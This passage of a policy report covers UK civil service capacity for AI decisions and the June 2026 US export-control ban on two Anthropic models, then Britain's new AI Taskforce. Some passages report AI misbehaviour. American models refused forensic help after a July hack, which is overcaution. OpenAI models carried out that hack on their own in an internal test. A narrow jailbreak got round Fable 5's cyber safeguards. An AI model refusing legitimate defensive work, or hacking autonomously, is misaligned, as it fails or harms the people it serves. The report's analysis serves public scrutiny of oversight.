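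The Vaccine Taskforce succeeded largely because it had what the teams in the study lacked, including measurable targets, relevant specialists and a panel of ministers with the authority to decide. An ordinary department could have all of these without direct access to the prime minister. The study describes such departments coping badly with urgency, but that does not necessarily mean governments need special units.

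### Turnover, pay and missing specialists

The table combines figures from the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) with two from the Public Accounts Committee hearing, one on vacancies and one on the pay of technical architects, who design how large computer systems fit together.

| Measure | Figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leaving their department in a year | 8.9% in 2024–25 | 12.7% in 2023–24 |
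| Senior civil servants' pay, after inflation | 24% lower than in 2010 | Median for all civil servants: 0.4% higher |
| Technical architects' pay | 35% below the private sector | A gap of about £30,000 a year |
| Digital and data staff | 5.3% of the civil service | Target for 2025: 6% |
| Digital vacancies | About 4,000 | Counted by the National Audit Office in a March 2024 report |
| Senior officials who consider their digital skills up to date | 20% | Earlier target: improve the skills of 90% |

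The fall in turnover may be less encouraging than it looks. If everyone is equally likely to leave, a department would lose a third of its staff within three years at the older rate and a quarter at the newer one. The Institute for Government suspects that hiring freezes caused much of the fall by leaving fewer jobs to move to. The figures also omit moves within a department, which may have increased. The health department's turnover exceeded 50% in 2022–23, as staff who had arrived during the pandemic moved on.

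When officials leave, ministers lose advisers who remember why the government made earlier decisions and which companies' claims turned out to be wrong. A replacement on an AI team has to learn both the job and a technology that has changed since the previous person started. The pay system encourages people to leave. *Curiosity and ‘crazy’ pay incentives* (Markson, 2026) reports that Dame Antonia Romeo, who became Cabinet Secretary in February 2026, told MPs it was "crazy" that moving jobs was the quickest way to get a pay rise.

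The pay gap and the vacancies also weaken advice by making departments depend on the suppliers they are supposed to question. David Knott, the government's chief technology officer, told the Public Accounts Committee that departments outsourced their most technical jobs most heavily. An official assessing an AI supplier's offer may therefore have no colleague who has built a similar system.

The digital and data profession has about 27,600 members, or 5.3% of the civil service, which is roughly 3,600 people short of the 6% target. Filling the 4,000 vacancies would have met that target. A later target, for one in ten civil servants to work in technology and digital jobs by about 2030, would require some 24,000 more people at the civil service's present size. Many digital staff design websites or manage projects, and few could judge a claim about a frontier model, so the civil service has less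 AI expertise than these numbers suggest.

The shortage matters most near the top, where officials sign off advice. Policy officials make up 26% of the senior civil service, and digital specialists only 6%. Before DSIT took over the government's central digital teams, 44% of its core department worked in policy and 6% in digital. A submission with a mistaken technical claim could pass through several levels of review without reaching anyone able to notice it. DSIT's review of digital government found a "culture gap" between the policy and digital professions, and few teams in which they worked together as equals. Munby told MPs that recruitment fails where digital specialists feel that policy-led teams do not listen to them.

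Low senior pay makes it harder to bring experienced outsiders into these posts, but departments can sometimes pay more. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office advertised a director's post with a salary of up to £163,000, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). That is more than AISI pays anyone below its senior leadership. But it was a single post, and its purpose was to promote the use of AI across departments rather than to question it.

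### Specialist careers, pay and hiring

The most widely supported repair is to let officials earn more without changing jobs. The digital profession already does this for high performers. The Foreign Office sets minimum terms for some posts, which may help explain why its staff turnover is among the lowest in Whitehall. The Institute for Government wants departments across the civil service to adopt both practices. An AI policy official who stayed for five years could then build expertise without giving up promotion or pay. Romeo agrees with the aim but wants people to keep some freedom to move, which she considers one of the job's attractions.

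Pay rises for staying would not be enough by themselves, because officials also move to escape dull work or to gain the private office experience that leads to promotion. In an earlier report on civil service pay, the Institute for Government warned that pay reform alone was unlikely to reduce turnover much.

Departments have made some progress in paying specialists more. By January 2025 nearly all of them used a separate pay framework for digital staff, though Cat Little, the civil service's chief operating officer, admitted that it would never fully match the private sector. *Smaller Better Higher Paid* (2025), from the think tank Policy Exchange, argues that taxpayers will accept higher salaries for the best officials only if the civil service becomes substantially smaller. Shrinking it could pay for specialists, but doing so through voluntary exit schemes risks losing the people with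 the best offers elsewhere, who in an AI team are likely to be the technical experts.

Faster external hiring would help sooner than training, because training a generalist takes years and recruiting someone who already knows the subject takes only months. Dzimwasha and colleagues want clearer rules for temporary appointments and more flexible exceptions to normal recruitment. At present many departments are making external hiring harder. In 2026 the Institute for Government complained that hiring freezes were shutting out external experts. It also proposed clearer routes for secondments, and compulsory training in policy-making for digital specialists. Secondments can grow quickly. DSIT brought in more than 100 people this way in its first year.

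Recruiting an expert helps only if the team knows how to use one. An official told Dzimwasha and colleagues about an independent adviser whom nobody had briefed or included in the team's work. A department that hired AI researchers on short contracts could easily waste their expertise in the same way, particularly if it asked them to comment on finished submissions instead of involving them when it chose the options.

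### Staged funding and plans for urgent decisions

Staged funding would make business cases easier to change. Dzimwasha and colleagues suggest that a business case should define how much risk is acceptable and explain how the team will test, change and expand its plan. For the imaginary £50 million purchase of computing power, the Treasury could release £5 million to rent machines for six months and agree in advance which results would unlock the rest. If the testers found that they needed different machines, the government would have committed only a tenth of the money. But if every stage needed its own 28-day review, much of the delay would return.

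Knott told MPs that a chatbot for the government's website, GOV.UK, took about a year to develop, and that the best methods for getting accurate answers and testing them changed about four times in that period. A contract that specified the first method would have been out of date well before the end. Munby said departments should not treat closing an unsuccessful pilot as a failure. Ministers may find this difficult, since opponents can present every cancelled pilot as waste.

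Standing procedures would spare officials from improvising each time something urgent happened. Dzimwasha and colleagues take COBR as their model, because it brings the right ministers together with a shared set of evidence and follows a plan that officials have practised. They recommend that departments prepare several things in advance:

- panels of academics who have already signed confidentiality agreements and passed security checks
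- teams that combine policy, legal, financial and technical staff
- exercises in which trained officials attack the assumptions behind a proposal
- a searchable archive of past advice, like the one the Treasury already has.

The academic panels would probably be the most valuable of these for AI. A department with security-cleared experts on call could get a second opinion on a company's claim within a day or two. But the procedure would have to specify who tells the experts what the government is trying to achieve, since nobody reliably told SAGE this.

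Faster departments would still have to wait for other ministers to agree. Al Carns, a minister who resigned in June 2026, wrote that decisions "that should take days, take months". When MPs put this to Romeo, she declined to comment on his letter but said she would examine when a policy needs a write-round, in which ministers seek their colleagues' agreement by letter, according to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Fewer write-rounds would save time, but officials would still need them when departments disagree.

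### Decades of promised reform

People who favour special units can reply that governments have promised such repairs for generations. They can cite Hill (2026), who writes in *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall* that parts of the Haldane report of 1918 or the Fulton report of 1968 could pass for new. Fulton criticised the civil service's reliance on generalists, a tradition that Romeo (2026), in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, traces to 1854. Hill does not favour special units himself, and wants the Cabinet Secretary to reform departments through stricter management of poor performance and tougher recruitment.

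Pay reform illustrates the delay. In 2021 ministers promised to reward officials for developing deeper expertise. The Institute for Government put the initial cost at £45 million, less than the imaginary computing purchase, and warned that failing to fund the change properly would be worse than doing nothing. The government announced performance-related pay progression only in May 2026, and only for senior civil servants. Romeo discussed it shortly afterwards in a blog post reported in Civil Service World's *‘Make it happen, make it better, make it count’*. EconoTimes' *UK Civil Service Chief Seeks Pay Reform to Address Staff Turnover* (2026) reports that the government set aside 1% of the senior pay bill. If one senior official in five benefited, their average rise would be about 5%. A wider review is due before summer 2027, six years after the original promise. At AISI's estimated rate,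 the length of hacking tasks that AI models can manage would grow more than two and a half times between Romeo's lecture in November 2026 and that deadline.

Reforms also lose the people in charge of them. Keir Starmer appointed Sir Chris Wormald as Cabinet Secretary in December 2024 to carry out "the complete rewiring of the British state" and sacked him 14 months later, according to *Civil Service Reform 28*, part of an online history of civil service reform. *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (Keenan, Dunlop and colleagues, 2026) points out that three ministers who had made progress with reform all changed jobs in September 2025. The government's long-term plan for its workforce, first due in summer 2025, slipped to the end of that year and then to the first half of 2026. In July 2026 the National Audit Office was still pressing for better workforce planning (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office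 and HM Treasury urged to 'up their game'*, 2026). Romeo told MPs that progress on capability would fall furthest short of the speed she wanted.

But some departmental reforms have worked. After a disastrous outbreak of foot and mouth disease among British livestock in 2001, the government set up expert forums and contingency plans, without creating a new unit under the prime minister. When the disease returned in 2007, the environment department activated its plans immediately, COBR met within hours of the first confirmed case, and ministers had quick access to scientists they trusted. Dzimwasha and colleagues report that the government contained the outbreak far more effectively than in 2001, with less disruption and economic damage.

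The comparison somewhat overstates what the reform achieved. In 2001 the virus had already spread widely before officials confirmed the first case, so the later outbreak was probably easier to contain. The department was also preparing for a disease it knew, and a plan written in 2002 was still useful five years later. An equivalent plan for AI would need frequent revision. The department didn't have to solve Whitehall's general problems with pay and careers either, because it was improving its response to one specific danger.

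That narrow purpose is probably why the reform succeeded when broader ones stalled. Departments could prepare for AI in a similarly limited way by clearing outside experts in advance, agreeing who would decide in an emergency, and funding purchases in stages. They could make these changes within months, although changes to spending rules would need the Treasury's agreement. Changes to careers and pay will take much longer, so for several years the government will need a central team to do work that most departments cannot.

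Special units can decline too. Britain's Government Digital Service, a central team founded in 2011, replaced a confusing collection of departmental websites with GOV.UK. The Institute for Government notes that people attributed its early success to cooperation with departments. The service then had seven heads in ten years, and the government stopped funding its system for proving identity online after costs overran. Britain fell from first place in the United Nations' ranking of digital government in 2016 to seventh in 2024, though other countries' progress may explain some of the fall. The political changes that interrupt wider reform can also disrupt a unit that depends on a few leaders and on departments' goodwill.

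A special unit can also help repair departments by testing a change on a small scale, as AISI did with the Class Approvals that the Civil Service Commission later extended to other organisations.

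## The US withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July. Ten days before the ban, the White House had told officials to set up a review process for such models, but they had not yet designed it when the ban came.

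### A voluntary review that existed only on paper

When President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he cancelled an order that had required leading AI companies to share safety test results with the government. His administration then took a hands-off approach, as *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) recounts. This began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, worried about what the model could do to the financial sector. On 17 April he and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the meeting as a possible thaw in relations. The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, after the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

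In May Trump postponed signing a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required officials to create classified tests within 60 days of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government networks, would use the tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A company could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The May draft had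 allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order also states that its section on model review does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the administration still had "little appetite to regulate the booming AI industry". Ten days later, Anthropic needed the government's permission to offer two of its models to foreigners.

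### From a warning to a ban in about a day

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warned the White House that users could bypass the safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback. On the morning of 12 June, Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, discussed the model with other senior officials.

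Officials then tried to persuade Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but neither side convinced the other. IAPP, citing Politico, quotes an official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". According to Fortune's *Inside Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then told Anthropic in a letter received at 5:21 p.m. that it needed government approval to make the two models available to foreign nationals.

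The decision lag, from Amazon's warning to the ban, was about a day. Lifting the controls took 18 days.

### Why the Commerce Department could act so quickly

Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad, mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology from rivals. American law makes these controls easy to change. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the general law that requires agencies to consult before regulating and lets companies challenge regulations in court. Companies can still bring constitutional challenges. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, as it did in 2022 to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick could therefore act without drafting a rule or publishing his reasons.

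The ban applied to foreign nationals inside the United States because the "deemed export" standard treats giving them controlled technology there as exporting it. Anthropic had to cut off access even for its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers this the first known American use of export controls in this way.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, calls the ban "a stark contradiction" of the executive order. The legal contradiction is weaker than this suggests, because the order only prevents officials from treating its own section on model review as authority for a licence. Another clause preserves the powers that departments hold under other laws, including the power Lutnick used. But a company reading the order on 2 June could reasonably have expected to release its models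 without permission.

### Who advised and who decided

Lutnick sent the letter, but it is not clear from the published accounts who made the decision.

| Body | Formal role | Known part in the June ban |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Decides which exports need a licence | Lutnick joined the calls and sent the letter |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of Commerce | Tests models by agreement with companies | Not public |
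| NSA | Decides which models the order covers | Not public |
| Treasury | Shares the lead in designing the voluntary review | Bessent joined the meeting and the calls |
| White House | Coordinates policy, and advises on the review through the cyber director | Wiles and Cairncross attended the meeting, and Cairncross joined the calls |

Least is known about the two bodies best equipped to test a model, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI's parent agency has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected CAISI's expertise to give it a meaningful role in future reviews. But the executive order does not name CAISI, and the May draft did not even include the commerce secretary among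 the people to consult. The Commerce Department, which imposed the ban, thus had only a small part in the process the White House had designed for such models.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. It is not publicly known whether the government's testers missed the bypass or found it and considered it minor. It is also not publicly known whether anyone in government reproduced Amazon's result before Lutnick wrote his letter.

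The people in charge of AI policy were also changing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the adviser David Sacks had left earlier in the year, that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, and that Cairncross and Bessent had clashed. Wiles did not usually handle AI policy day to day.

The technical advice known to have mattered most therefore came from a private company, Amazon. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the flaw, which makes its warning more credible. But it also develops its own AI models, so it was not a disinterested adviser. The government needed its own specialists to check the claim, as AISI had checked Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview in April.

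### The models return while OpenAI delays its own

Over the weekend after the ban, Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington. More than 30 people from industry and universities soon signed a letter asking the government to release the model. They cited international competition and the need to repair weaknesses in computer networks (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*). On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026).

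The US government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. This wording is too vague for another company to work out what it would have to do.

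By then the government had also influenced the release of a competing model. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". The table compares the two cases.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Legal requirement for a licence | Request to limit the launch |
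| Timing | Three days after Fable's public release | Before public release |
| Immediate effect | Every customer lost access | Only selected partners gained access |
| Clearance for wide release | 30 June, after 18 days | 8 July, after 12 days |

The second case was much less disruptive, because no customer yet depended on GPT-5.6. This is the main practical advantage of reviewing a model before release. Neither case followed the procedure in the executive order, since officials had until 1 August to design it.

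### The administration's security case

Officials believed the bypass gave people access to dangerous hacking abilities, and Fable was a model anyone could use. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reports that Amazon's findings made the White House worry about access from China. A senior official quoted in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns for the export controls.

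Anthropic's defence depends on the difference between universal and narrow jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, while a narrow one works only in particular circumstances. The company says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow one. The possible jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor weaknesses that were already known. Anthropic says that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. It also argues that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for now, so withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt almost all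 new releases.

Whether the ban was justified depends largely on how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, removing Fable denied attackers very little. Officials could reply that a skilled attacker might achieve more with the bypass than one demonstration showed. Specialists could have tested both claims by giving the same code to several models, with and without the bypass, and then trying harder targets. This would probably have taken days or weeks.

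Acting before the tests can be sensible because a suspension, unlike a serious cyberattack, can be reversed. But Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the danger, which is harder to justify because it made it difficult for the company to fix the problem or dispute the finding. Haste does not fully explain the omission, since Whitty's paper of 18 March 2020 was also urgent but set out his assumptions clearly enough for others to find the mistake later.

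The Hugging Face hack in July strengthened the general case for government powers, and even senators who criticised the Anthropic ban wrote that the government "cannot be passive". But OpenAI's models carried out the hack on their own during an internal test, so a ban on foreign users would not have prevented it.

Some critics suspect a political motive. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, points to the administration's "bad blood with Anthropic" and its record of punishing opponents. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic did have a dispute with the Pentagon, and officials gave it an order but gave OpenAI a request. But Bessent and Wiles had been repairing relations with Anthropic since April. Officials also asked Amodei to act voluntarily first, and they limited OpenAI's release too. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration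 might have done the same.

### A licensing system without a law

In early August, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials, including Bessent, Lutnick, Wiles and Cairncross. The offices of Senators Mark Warner (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026) and Adam Schiff (2026) both published the letter. The senators accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers, but complained that the standards and the decision-making were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable".

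They asked nine questions and requested answers within 30 days. Several of these amount to a list of what a settled process would need:

- published standards for deciding when a model is too dangerous
- named agencies and officials responsible for each decision
- a way to distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability
- a chance for the company to submit technical evidence and appeal
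- records of any changes to a model that officials demand.

Companies had little chance of knowing which agencies judged the risk and made the decisions if Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, still had to ask.

Other critics went further and described the arrangement as a licensing system that Congress had never approved. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the supposedly voluntary testing programme was really a compulsory approval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the ban "the worst version" of licensing, because officials had acted arbitrarily and after the release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* described the executive order as typical of an administration that prefers broad discretion to ordinary rule-making.

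The description clearly fits the Anthropic case, in which the law required a licence. It fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI could legally have refused the request. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models, so refusing would have been risky. Conner argues that this threat makes the system voluntary "in name only". He also imagines how a president could abuse it, for example by giving only one political party access to a new model before an election, or by holding back a competitor of a company the president's family had invested in. He gives no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders could not easily detect such favouritism if the rules and the list of partners were secret.

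### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August, roughly on time, but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 13 October), lists basic questions that outsiders could not answer: which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Companies that have not seen the framework's thresholds cannot easily plan launches around them, and courts and congressional committees cannot check whether officials have followed secret rules.

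*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers had read the framework, while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* shows that the text was still unpublished in September, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

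The government has a good reason to keep the exact hacking tests secret, but not the whole framework. If it published the tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worried the NSA. Tech Policy Press, a non-profit news site, suggests publishing the level of capability that triggers a review while keeping the tests classified. Similarly, the government already publishes the performance limits above which export controls apply to computer chips. It could also publish deadlines and appeal rules, which have no obvious value to an attacker.

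### The effect on allies

The controls applied to allies as well as rivals. British users lost access for about three weeks, according to Coleman and Lawrence's essay *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, published by the Centre for British Progress. Americans also lost access, but only because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. With one, it could have kept serving Americans while the ban on everyone else remained.

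Coleman and Lawrence report that the controls also cut off AISI, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. The timing was particularly unhelpful, because independent testers could have checked whether the bypass was as serious as Amazon believed. The episode also showed that AISI could lose access to models, three months before the White House asked companies to delay giving it new ones. Britain regained early access in October, but outsiders cannot read the framework, so they do not know whether it allows the White House to make the same request again.

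Customers lost access only briefly, and Anthropic's other models remained available, but the harm to trust may last longer. Another Tech Policy Press article argues that few foreign businesses will want to depend on models that somebody can "unplug" overnight, and that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, published in an Indian policy newsletter, connects the two June cases to the question of whether other countries can rely on American AI. A customer could reduce the risk by keeping a second supplier ready, though a second American supplier would be subject to the same government.

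The senators feared that customers would turn to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June ban, but share prices rise for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that customers switched. Their better example is that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July hack because American models refused to help with the forensic work. The June ban did not cause those refusals, but if the government may withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak, developers have a strong reason to make their safeguards even stricter, even when this hinders people defending their own systems.

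### Proposals for a standing process in Congress

Anthropic agrees with many of its critics that the government should be able to block unsafe models. In its statement, the company asks for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, combined with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president. With such a power, officials could act almost as quickly as they did in June 2026, because they could suspend a model first and defend their reasons shortly afterwards.

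In July, the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, described the choice as continuing with voluntary cooperation or requiring tests before release. It warned that a voluntary review could miss important models if developers declined to take part. By the end of the year, Congress had several bills to consider. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, and the MONITOR Act, from Schiff, would both create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, making the disputed licence explicit. None had become law by early December 2026, according to Transformer's survey of the main bills.

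Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, instead proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), dated four days after the ban, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields.

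The initiative would define levels of AGI, rehearse possible crises and write plans for responding to them. The plans would have to specify how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters in an emergency. Officials would look for gaps in the department's legal powers and study whether it should build AGI itself in a secure central project. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level education or equivalent experience in AI or a related subject, and they would spend at least 90 days at a time working in leading laboratories and companies. Blair and Hague had recommended similar exercises and exchanges for Britain in 2023.

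Rehearsals could have helped in June 2026, when Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross had to decide within hours what evidence they needed and what to tell Anthropic. But the amendment would prepare the Pentagon, which was the wrong department for that decision. Commerce controls exports, and the Pentagon would mainly have to coordinate with it. The exchange programme would also be awkward while the Pentagon was treating one of the leading AI companies as a security risk.

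The first report to Congress would be due 180 days after the amendment became law. The last confirmed step is that Harrigan submitted the text to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House may debate.

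## The prime minister's AI Taskforce and Cabinet committee, 2026

Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister on 20 July 2026 and moved responsibility for AI into his own office within a week. He broke up DSIT, the department that ran AI policy and housed AISI, and set up an AI Taskforce whose chair reports directly to him. In late November, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and a warning from AISI tested how the new arrangement handled urgent decisions.

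### From DSIT to the centre

The reorganisation began on Burnham's first full day in office, as Johnstone (2026) reports in *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government'*. A new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC) brought together No 10, an office called No 10 North and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. On 24 July, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that the AI Taskforce would also sit in the OPMC, which would take over responsibility for AISI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would attend Cabinet, where he could speak without being a full member.

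There is a good case for running AI policy from the centre, because DSIT had no authority over the other departments whose work AI affects, and a prime minister can settle arguments between them. But breaking up a department takes time. Officials have to divide its budgets, contracts and staff, and a team with a half-finished business case has to find out which accounting officer must now sign it. Members of the House of Lords quickly used an urgent question to press the government on funding and strategy for AI and science, according to Computer Weekly's *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair*. On 30 November AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT, though that may just be an outdated footer.

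The Taskforce's chair is Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, who had resigned as science minister days earlier. He proposed the Vaccine Taskforce and helped to set it up, but Kate Bingham chaired it, although the press release credits him with leading it. During the pandemic he gave the then prime minister urgent technical advice, and he has also run research in a large company. The government also made him chair of a programme to develop the area between Oxford and Cambridge.

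The press release gives the Vaccine Taskforce as the model and attributes its success to being "an empowered unit" with clear accountability to the prime minister. It doesn't mention that Bingham's team also had a narrow task, measurable targets and a regulator to test every product, which are the hardest things to copy for AI. The new Taskforce's remit is to transform public services and to spread growth and prosperity across the country. That work has no clear end point, and the announcement sets no closing date.

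### Who reports to whom

The reporting lines are easy to misread, because Vallance and the Taskforce he chairs report to different people.

| Person or body | Role | Stated reporting line |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Vallance | Chairs the Taskforce | Directly to the prime minister |
| AI Taskforce | Directs and carries out the government's AI strategy, and leads on AI adoption in public services | To the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and the AI minister |
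| Kanishka Narayan | AI minister, leads the Taskforce | None stated, but he attends Cabinet |
| Ollie Ilott | Director general, leads the Taskforce's officials | None stated |
| AISI | Tests frontier AI | Part of the OPMC's responsibilities |

Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) announced Ilott's appointment on 10 August. A minister, a chair and a senior official therefore all lead the Taskforce in some sense. Narayan is also one of the two people the Taskforce reports to. Haigh, the first secretary of state, has no stated authority over it, although the press release describes it as "based with" her.

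The chair and the unit also had separate reporting lines in 2020, when Bingham reported to Boris Johnson and the official responsible for her taskforce's performance reported to a department's accounting officer. The split makes sense because it gives an outside expert access to the prime minister but not control of public money. It worked then partly because Bingham and the officials wanted to buy the same thing. If Vallance and Narayan disagreed about what the AI Taskforce was for, its staff would have to follow Narayan and Romeo, and Vallance's only remedy would be to persuade Burnham.

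Burnham lost another source of advice at the end of September, ten weeks after he took office, when Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as his AI adviser and as AISI's chief technology officer for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the Taskforce, so the government kept some of her time. The value of a direct line to the prime minister depends on who the adviser is, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) named no successor, promising one "in due course".

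### Control of money, staff and departments

The July announcement gave the Taskforce no budget of its own and did not mention any exemption from Treasury controls. Unless the Treasury has agreed otherwise, the Taskforce's spending still needs an accounting officer's approval, however much access Vallance has to Burnham.

Romeo heads the civil service, so the Taskforce's officials ultimately answer to her, but their loyalties may be divided. Keenan explains in *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities*, an Institute for Government commentary, that officials in a taskforce often still formally belong to their home departments. Someone lent to the Taskforce for a year may therefore depend on another permanent secretary for their next job.

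Control over departments is the biggest gap. The Taskforce is supposed to lead on "enabling" public bodies to adopt AI, but the announcement gives it no power to instruct them. Each secretary of state still decides what their own department does.

Suppose the Taskforce wanted DWP to use an AI system to read claimants' letters, and Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, thought the system unsafe. Ilott's team could present evidence to DWP's officials, Romeo could press the department's permanent secretary, and Narayan could raise the matter in Cabinet. If none of this worked, Vallance could appeal to Burnham, the only one of them who could realistically overrule McFadden. The Taskforce's influence over departments therefore depends on how often the prime minister is willing to take its side, and doing so every week would annoy the ministers he relies on.

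### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On Thursday 26 November, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, took its online services offline as a precaution after discovering a cyberattack. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that payments continued but the services were still unavailable on 1 December. Some of the affected systems held personal data, and the department said it had no evidence that any had been lost.

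AI's role in the attack is less clear than the headlines suggested. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" it. His office's statement that day used only the earlier, weaker wording. According to *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026), McFadden told the Commons that his department "believed" the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI, but he would not name an attacker and said attribution would take time. The government did not explain which agency had made the assessment, or whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

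The National Cyber Security Centre had recently reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but stressed that they exploited familiar weaknesses. If the DWP attack was like those attacks, the remedy is mostly ordinary security work that departments already know they have neglected. Martin notes that in January 2026 the government admitted that its approach to protecting its own systems had failed, and that it could not meet a target of fixing known weaknesses in every government organisation by 2030.

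Burnham also told MPs that the centre had recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI, and the figure does not show how many of the attacks succeeded.

### AISI's letter of 29 November

In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, warned about the different danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement.

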